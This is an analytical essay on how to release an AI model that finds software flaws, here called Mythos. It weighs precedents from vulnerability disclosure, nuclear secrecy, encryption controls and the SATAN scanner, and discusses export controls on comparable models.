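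In 1993 some security researchers started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a software flaw. This approach, called full disclosure, embarrassed makers into acting quickly, but attackers could read the list too. In 2000 CERT adopted a compromise. It would tell the maker first and, in most cases, publish after 45 days, whether or not there was a patch.

The dispute intensified again in 2001, when a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in a day through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier, but many of the victims had not installed it. A Microsoft manager still blamed researchers who published working attack methods, calling the practice "information anarchy".

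Software makers at first called private reporting of flaws "responsible disclosure", which implied that everyone else was irresponsible. Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010, while Moussouris was working there. From 2014, Google's team of security researchers popularized a 90-day deadline. The deadline is the important part of the arrangement because it gives the maker time to repair the flaw and assures the researcher that the maker can't keep it quiet forever.

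### Why this is the closest precedent, and where it fails

Mythos is more like SATAN than like a bomb or an encryption program. Mythos and SATAN can each help both attackers and defenders, but defenders benefit only if they fix the flaws the tools find. Anthropic also took its procedure for reporting flaws from the compromise that researchers later reached.

The good outcome of SATAN's release in 1995 is only weak reassurance about Mythos. Intruders already had similar tools, and every weakness SATAN scanned for had a known remedy, but not all the flaws Mythos finds have one.

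Coordinated disclosure also assumes that each flawed program has a maker who can fix it. A researcher who finds a mistake in a browser knows whom to tell, and the danger mostly ends when users install the patch. A model finds flaws in thousands of programs at once. Some of these programs belong to volunteers with no time to fix them, some to companies that have closed, and some to banks that wrote them for their own use and have never shown them to anyone. Releasing the model would in effect disclose every flaw it can find, including those its developer has never looked for.

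Security researchers have occasionally had to coordinate on a larger scale. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It affected many companies' products, so he met their engineers in secret. They could all agree on a remedy for this single flaw, and they released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month, but someone guessed them and they leaked after 13 days.

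Disclosure deadlines are also harder to apply. A 90-day limit pressures a company to assign engineers it would rather use elsewhere, but it does little to a volunteer who already has more reports than he can read. If Anthropic had published every unpatched flaw after 90 days, it would have given attackers a long list of targets, but without a deadline some software makers may never fix the flaws.

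### Choosing a precedent

| | Fission research, 1939–40 | Hydrogen bomb design, 1979 | Strong encryption, 1991–2000 | SATAN, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the capability | A few physics laboratories | Five governments | Programmers and companies in many countries | Two programmers, though intruders had similar tools |
| How easily others could copy it | Easily, for a well-equipped laboratory | The design, easily; the bomb, only with a large industry | Very easily | Very easily |
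| Could people contain its use | For a while, if physicists kept quiet | Mostly, because the materials are scarce | No | No |
| Who gained from publication | Physicists who wanted credit and funding | The magazine and, in its view, voters | People who wanted privacy, and software companies | Administrators and intruders |
| Who could enforce a pause | Nobody in 1939; journal editors in 1940 | A court, for six months | The government, against companies but not individuals | Nobody |

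People who favour restraint tend to compare AI to nuclear weapons. In May 2023 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and hundreds of others signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

This precedent is an imperfect guide because nobody needed Fermi's figure for carbon to protect a city. Breit's committee could keep it from Germany and still show it to the few physicists who had a use for it. Anthropic tried something similar by giving Mythos to selected partners, but the people who have to repair the world's software are far more numerous and mostly don't know one another. Some of them go without a model for as long as it stays secret. Supporters of restraint can fairly answer that Szilard wanted only to delay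 a few results, and that a delay of months may be enough for the most important repairs.

Advocates of openness prefer the comparison with encryption, where officials predicted disaster, restricted a useful technology for years and then gave up. But those officials mainly feared being unable to read criminals' messages, not attacks on other people's computers. Also, nobody needed time to prepare for the encryption program PGP, whereas a software maker who hears about a flaw before attackers do can fix it.

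The encryption case is more persuasive on whether controls can last. Controls on encryption failed largely because people could get it elsewhere, and the same reasoning would apply to a technology used for attack. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece from Foreign Policy in Focus, applies it to Fable 5 and concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. That seems right for Fable 5's ordinary work on code. But the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind at building exploits in July, so a restriction could delay access to that capability for some time.
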